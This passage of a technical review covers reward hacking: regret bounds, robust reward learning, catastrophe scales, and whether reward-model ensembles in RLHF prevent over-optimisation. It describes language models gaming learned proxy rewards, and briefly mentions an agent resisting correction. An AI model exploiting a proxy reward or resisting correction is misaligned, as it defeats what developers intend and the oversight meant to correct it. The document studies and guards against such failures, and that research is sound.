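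The guarantee depends on most of the feedback being accurate. If a supervisor made the same mistake everywhere, the majority vote would be wrong, and Everitt and colleagues say that handling such errors probably requires different assumptions.

Correcting the agent later can also limit regret. Turner's thesis supposes that after t steps a supervisor replaces the agent's policy with the best one for the true reward. If the agent has always stayed in states from which it can return to its starting state within k steps, its proportional regret is at most

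1 − γ^(t+k),

even if every reward is possible. With γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10, this is about 0.1. The bound of one half no longer applies, because the agent's later behaviour now depends on the true reward. But the supervisor has to know the best policy and the agent must not resist correction, and the thesis calls the first of these demands unrealistic. If the agent's early actions are irreversible, correction may also come too late.

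### Measuring what the feedback leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli use the same minimax idea to measure how useful feedback is. They assign a loss to each possible use of a learned reward, which for planning is regret. The robust choice minimises the largest loss over all rewards consistent with the feedback, and they call its worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that use. The best-case methods described earlier don't show how large the true loss could be.

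Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one given policy is than another, but does not choose a policy. Let m and M be the smallest and largest differences between the two policies' returns under the rewards consistent with the feedback. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its worst-case error is (M − m)/2. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the required data and computation grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided some reward satisfies all the feedback with a margin.

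In their demonstration, a road has three lanes containing balls, squares and triangles. A simulated person named Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, so always steering right is worth 0.39 more to her than always steering left. From six pieces of feedback, the algorithm found that the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. It estimated 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have produced an error of 1.64.

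The range includes both signs, so the comparison is contested in the sense used earlier, and a proxy would have to score the two policies equally to pass the universal test. The estimate of 0.2 correctly favours steering right, but the error bound does not guarantee this.

If the goal is to learn a reward rather than a policy, the robust answer is the centre of the consistent set, which may lie outside the set itself. The centre of the first owner's two candidates is [1, 1.5, 2.5]. It minimises the largest possible error, even though it failed the existential test on randomised policies.

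### Preparing more than one policy

So far the designer has had to commit to one policy. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, let her prepare k policies and pick the best one when she learns which candidate is true, shortly before deployment. Each candidate is a complete model of the environment, so candidates may differ in transitions as well as rewards. The aim is to choose the k policies that minimise her largest possible regret after she picks the best one.

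This can require far fewer policies than the universal definition requires proxies. On a broad policy set, each of a hundred non-constant candidates needs its own proxy if no two are equivalent. But different rewards can share a best policy. If the first owner considers a hundred possible values for the kitchen, all positive, cleaning every room has zero regret under all of them.

Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the best set of policies is NP-hard, even when k is 1. They start from a standard logic problem, which is to set variables to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, and each condition becomes a model in which the agent earns a reward if one of its choices satisfies that condition. A policy has zero regret in every model exactly when it solves the logic problem. The proof uses deterministic policies and models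 with different transitions, so it does not conflict with the linear program for a finite list of rewards in a known environment.

Their exact algorithm, KAPS, searches for a way to group the models and a shared policy for each group. Limited to one policy and five minutes, it proved its answer optimal in 9 of 13 test problems, while an earlier exact method did so in 3. Adding a second policy always reduced regret more than adding any further policy. It eliminated regret in a power-management problem and in a grid with holes in unknown places, and substantially reduced it in the others.

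Only some of these tests involved uncertain rewards. In a maintenance problem, for example, the cost of labour and materials was unknown. The method also requires someone to identify the true model before deployment, and reward hacking is a concern largely because nobody can do this for the true reward. The method is most useful when the user's answer to a late question can show which of a few policies suits her.

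### Regret and harm

Regret can be the same for a missed opportunity and for actual damage. A regret of 1 could mean that a robot earned 1 when it could have earned 2, or that it lost 1 when the best option was to do nothing. The proxy is hackable in both cases, but the outcomes are very different. Marklund and colleagues therefore object to using either regret or hackability as a measure of catastrophe.

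| Robot and proxy | True reward | Result of maximising the proxy | Regret | Change compared with no robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination of rooms, [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1.5, 3] | Cleans every room | 0 | +5.5 |
| One room at most, [1.2, 1, 1] | [1, 1.5, 3] | Cleans the attic | 2 | +1 |
| Floor polishes, 1 for using either | 1 for the right polish, −3 for the wrong one | May use the wrong polish | 4 | −3 |

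The last column uses the baseline value, the return if nobody deploys the agent. To separate accidents from catastrophes, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the orthogonal value. This is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program. If V is the agent's expected return, its performance is η-catastrophic when

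V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

An agent at the baseline has an η of 0, and one that destroys all the advantages of the present situation has an η of 1.

They calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. The reward is highest near one unknown square and lowest near another. Past human activity has brought the world close to the high-reward square, and the world keeps moving closer if nobody deploys an agent. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a square chosen without regard to the designer's preferences has an expected reward of 0. A return of 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic. No policy can earn more than 10, so the baseline may have a regret of up to 2.2, even though it does no harm.

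Marklund and colleagues reject the worst attainable return as a reference point because only a malicious agent would aim for it. They imagine a designer with a phobia of spiders who is building a city in Minecraft. The worst outcome is a city in which every structure resembles a giant spider. They argue that a random arrangement of blocks, with neither the desired buildings nor the spiders, better represents the damage from an agent with unrelated goals. They also object to defining reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. The base policy may be so good that a policy can do worse without being harmful, and a single reference point cannot distinguish a slight shortfall from a disaster.

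The new scale has weaknesses too. The shortest program depends on the programming language, and the argument that simple distributions are catastrophic in Minecraft is informal. The agent's performance is also an average over the designer's uncertainty, including uncertainty about her own preferences, so an agent that usually matches the baseline but has a 1% chance of reducing everything to the orthogonal value is only 0.01-catastrophic.

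## Which definition fits the training of language models?

Developers commonly train language models on a learned proxy reward, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure amounts to a one-step decision problem in which prompts are the states and complete responses are the actions. The visit count of a prompt and a response is the probability of the prompt times the probability of that response to it, so a policy's return is its average reward over prompts and responses.

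If the responses do not affect which prompts arrive, a reward that depends only on the prompt is constant. Two non-constant rewards are equivalent if one equals the other times a positive factor, plus an amount that may vary with the prompt. The factor must be the same for every prompt, because otherwise improving the answers to one prompt at the expense of another could raise one reward and lower the other.

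### Which policies count

A language model ordinarily gives every possible response a nonzero probability. If responses have a maximum length, the policies that do this form an open set, so Theorem 1 applies.

Most training methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's responses, where π is the new policy and π₀ the starting one. Theorem 1 still applies when this divergence is limited. The divergence is zero at the starting model and changes continuously around it, so any positive limit admits every policy close enough to the start, and those policies include an open set. This is a short deduction, as are the other statements about policy sets below that have no source given.

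The limit on divergence restricts how much true return a model can lose. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D changes the probability of any group of responses by at most √(D/2). If true rewards span a range B, the true return can fall by at most B√(D/2). At D = 0.02 this bound is a tenth of the range, but from D = 2 upwards it allows a loss of the entire range. Optimisation often goes beyond D = 2. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the user keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a divergence of about 8.4 by the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

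Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact expression for the change in true return. Suppose training maximises the proxy reward r minus λ times the KL divergence. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/λ), and for a given prompt the true return changes by

Cov(t, exp(r/λ)) / E[exp(r/λ)],

where t is the true reward and both quantities are taken over the starting model's responses. When λ is large, this is approximately Cov(t, r)/λ. A light push on the proxy therefore helps if the proxy and the true reward correlate under the starting model, which is the condition that Laidlaw and colleagues impose. As λ shrinks, the exponential gives almost all the weight to the responses with the highest proxy scores, and the correlation over ordinary responses stops mattering.

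Suppose the starting model writes a useless answer 49.5% of the time, a good answer 49.5% of the time and a confident falsehood 1% of the time. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, respectively, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The true return starts at 0.485. It rises to 0.66 with λ = 1, at a KL divergence of 0.13, but falls to −0.05 with λ = 0.25, at a divergence of 2.

A developer may only be choosing among ten saved checkpoints, or among best-of-n policies with n up to some limit. These sets are finite, so by Theorem 2 an imperfect proxy can be unhackable on them, provided the visit counts do not all lie on one line. For best-of-n, a developer can check this by plotting the average true reward against n. The average proxy score rises with n, so the proxy is unhackable on this set exactly when the average true reward never falls as n grows. But the proxy also determines which policies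 are in the set, so a pass for one reward model gives no information about another.

The policies that one fixed network can express may form neither a finite set nor a broad one. If its weights can be any real numbers, it can express infinitely many policies. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses to a single prompt, and a network with a trillion weights can change their probabilities in at most a trillion independent directions. Its policies therefore contain no open set, and Theorem 1 does not apply. (Real computers store weights with limited precision, which makes the set finite, though far too large to list.)

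This gives little protection. If the gradients of the proxy return and the true return with respect to the weights point in different directions at any setting of the weights, some small change of weights is a reversal, as in the proof of Theorem 1. An unhackable proxy would therefore need the two gradients to point in the same direction at every setting where neither is zero. That can happen if the model has a single adjustable weight that makes all its responses more or less detailed, since both returns may rise with detail. With billions of adjustable weights, it would be very unlikely unless the rewards were equivalent.

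### Reward models that fit the same data

The natural admissible set consists of the reward models that fit the preference data about equally well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show how varied these models can be. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences, again with different seeds. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest reward models predicted held-out human choices with 71.4% accuracy on average and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Training a language model against one of the two made their rankings of responses diverge further.

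Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models that shared one frozen network and differed only in the final layer. The gap between a preferred and a rejected response varied widely across the ten, so the models differed by more than a constant. This is weaker evidence of conflict than the different choices among 16 responses, because rewards that differ only by a positive factor would show the same variation and still rank all policies identically. Neither a positive factor nor a constant can explain the different choices.

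The main way to estimate this uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. An ensemble is a small sample of the admissible set, usually three to ten models, and a proxy that is safe against all of them may be hackable against the next one trained. The existential definition is of no use here, since every member of the ensemble passes it when used as the proxy.

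### Minimum, mean and penalty

Coste and colleagues describe three ways to combine the scores that an ensemble's members give each prompt and response into one proxy: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. Here λ sets the strength of the variance penalty, not of the KL penalty.

The mean corresponds to the mean-reward definition, with equal probability on each member. The minimum has the same motive as the universal definition, because a response scores well only if every member scores it well. The penalty for disagreement lies between them. If Rᵢ is the score from member i, μ is the mean and k is the number of members, the penalised score equals

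Σ wᵢRᵢ, with wᵢ = (1 − λ(Rᵢ − μ))/k.

These weights add up to 1, so the score is a mixture that gives more weight to members with lower scores. Suppose four members score a response at 2 and one scores it at −3. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling, the member that gave −3 gets 60% of the weight and the penalised score is −1. If a member's score exceeds the mean by more than 1/λ, its weight becomes negative, so the penalised score can fall below every member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the estimate at about 71% for an ensemble of five.

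### The minimum for each response and for each policy

"The worst case over the ensemble" can mean two things. Coste and colleagues use one of them, taking the ensemble's lowest reward for each response. This assigns a number to each pair of prompt and response, so it is an ordinary reward function and Theorem 1 applies to it.

It can even have a unanimous reversal. Suppose one reward model favours lists and another favours prose.

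| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prose | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Vague one-liner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A language model that writes lists half the time and prose otherwise has a return of 1 under both reward models, but an average minimum of 0. Switching to the vague one-liner raises the average minimum to 0.5 but lowers the return to 0.5 under both reward models.

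The alternative is to compute each member's average over all prompts and responses, then take the smallest average. This is the worst-case return described earlier, which has no unanimous reversals and which Theorem 1 does not cover. In the example it falls from 1 to 0.5, so it ranks the two policies correctly. With many prompts, the two methods can differ even without randomisation, since a model could answer half the prompts with lists and the rest with prose.

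If the proxy reward is the ensemble's minimum for each response and the true reward is in the ensemble, the proxy return is a lower bound on the true return, because the average of the minimums is never greater than any member's average. However, an increase in the proxy return does not guarantee an increase in the true return. The minimum for each response is also easier to optimise than the worst-case return, because standard training algorithms need a score for each response. To optimise the worst-case return, a developer would have to track every member's average and keep shifting weight to whichever is lowest.

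Reward models usually learn from differences between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the data cannot determine a constant added to all of a model's scores for that prompt. Both minimums depend on these constants. If we add 5 to all of Model 2's scores in the table, it ranks the responses as before, but the minimum now equals Model 1's score everywhere and favours the list. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a minimum is meaningless unless something fixes these constants, and they train each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses rewards implied by several trained language models. It subtracts each model's average score on other data for the same prompt, then takes the minimum for each response. The mean needs no such correction,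 because constants in the members only add a constant to the mean. The variance does, since a shift in one member changes how much the members appear to disagree about each response.

### Experiments with the three rules

Early results favoured the cautious proxies, the minimum and the penalty, over the mean. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They used it to label the preference data for ensembles of five much smaller reward models, and in one version they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, the stand-in's score never fell with the minimum or the penalty, but it fell with the mean when the labels were noisy. As far as these measurements show, the minimum and the penalty were therefore unhackable against the stand-in on this finite policy set, while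 the mean was hackable.

In experiments with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the minimum and the penalty reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found the minimum worse than the alternatives overall, although the differences were small and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The diversity of the ensemble also mattered. In best-of-n sampling of summaries, responses chosen using the mean beat those of the starting model 90% of the time when the ensemble's members came from different pretraining runs and 87.3% when they shared one. Responses chosen using a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. A larger reward model,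 trained on the same preferences, judged the comparisons.

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, compared all three rules in PPO training of a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each ensemble had four reward models trained with different seeds. They also tested two versions of their own method, which merges several specialised parts of a network into a single reward model. One version had four of these parts active for each token, and the other had six. They used GPT-4.1 nano to compare responses from language models trained with their method against responses from those trained with each ensemble.

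| Opponent | Six-part version wins / loses | Four-part version wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% / 17.6% | 11.8% / 17.1% |
| Penalty | 23.9% / 13.7% | 16.5% / 9.6% |
| Minimum | 28.3% / 11.5% | 27.0% / 9.6% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Both versions did best against the minimum and worst against the mean, which suggests that the mean was the strongest rule and the minimum the weakest. This evidence is indirect because the ensembles were never compared with each other. The reward models were also weak. On one set of human judgements about helpfulness, all three ensembles were about 55% accurate, barely better than chance.

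*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared the rules more directly and found almost no difference between them. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and an ensemble of five reward models chose one. Selecting by the mean gave a correct answer to 12 problems, while selecting by the minimum and by the penalty each gave 13. The best single reward model chose correctly on 9, and a perfect judge would have done so on 44. On average, ensembles of five did slightly better than single reward models, by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). But the small model's answers were correct only 3% of the time, which left few chances to distinguish the rules, and the experiment tested selection rather than training.

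Banerjee and colleagues tested another kind of uncertainty penalty. They used the ensemble mean as the reward and multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the ensemble's variance, so the model could move further from its starting behaviour where the reward models agreed. They trained GPT-2 eighty times with this method and eighty times with ordinary PPO, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The share of runs that scored below the starting model was 5% with the variance penalty and 29% with ordinary PPO. The average rewards were 0.34 and 0.31, which is not a significant difference. The benefit was a lower risk of a bad run, which comparing average rewards alone would miss. Some of this benefit may come from a stronger KL penalty overall, since the median variance was above 3 on every benchmark they checked, while ordinary PPO used a multiplier of 1.

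The newer experiments do not support taking the minimum as a general rule. It probably succeeded early on partly because randomly flipped labels give each small reward model some errors of its own. A minimum or a penalty can remove such errors, but not an error that all the models share.

### When every member makes the same mistake

If all the reward models overrate the same responses, the true reward lies outside the admissible set. A policy change may then be harmful even if every member of the set scores it as an improvement.

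Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors in ensembles with different pretraining runs. In their helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training on the ensemble, roughly 50% of responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was human preference, and became shorter and left out numbers when the reward was factual accuracy. The ensemble members agreed about these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes responses far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

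Using ensemble members from different developers does not necessarily prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average judgement of itself and three others from different families. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average judgement kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab work out how much averaging can help. If k reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

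σ² × (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k).

If each reward model's error has variance σ² and the errors have pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging four models reduces the variance to 0.625σ², and no number of models can bring it below 0.5σ². In one test, four real reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the test measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared by all four. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on the average of n reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of 1/√n, under assumptions they call mild. This convergence requires the models' errors to cancel, and averaging does not cancel errors that the models share.

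The members' scores cannot reveal an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding a function h of the prompt and response to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. This works for any h whose average over the candidate responses to each prompt is zero. For example, if every reward model gives lists an extra point, lists may really be a point better, or all the models may overrate them by a point.

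A designer who allowed for every possible h would have to count every reward function as a candidate, up to a constant for each prompt. On a broad policy set, only constant proxies would then pass the universal test, while every proxy would pass the existential one. To narrow the set of candidates, the designer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a check of whether a mathematical answer is correct.

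Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on the quality lost in best-of-n sampling that uses two outside measures of quality with unrelated errors. They tested it on GSM8K, where one measure was an exact comparison with the known answer. With 80 problems, the bound was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of responses. Open-ended prompts have no exact answer to check, so Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families on such prompts and found a correlation of −0.21 between their rankings.
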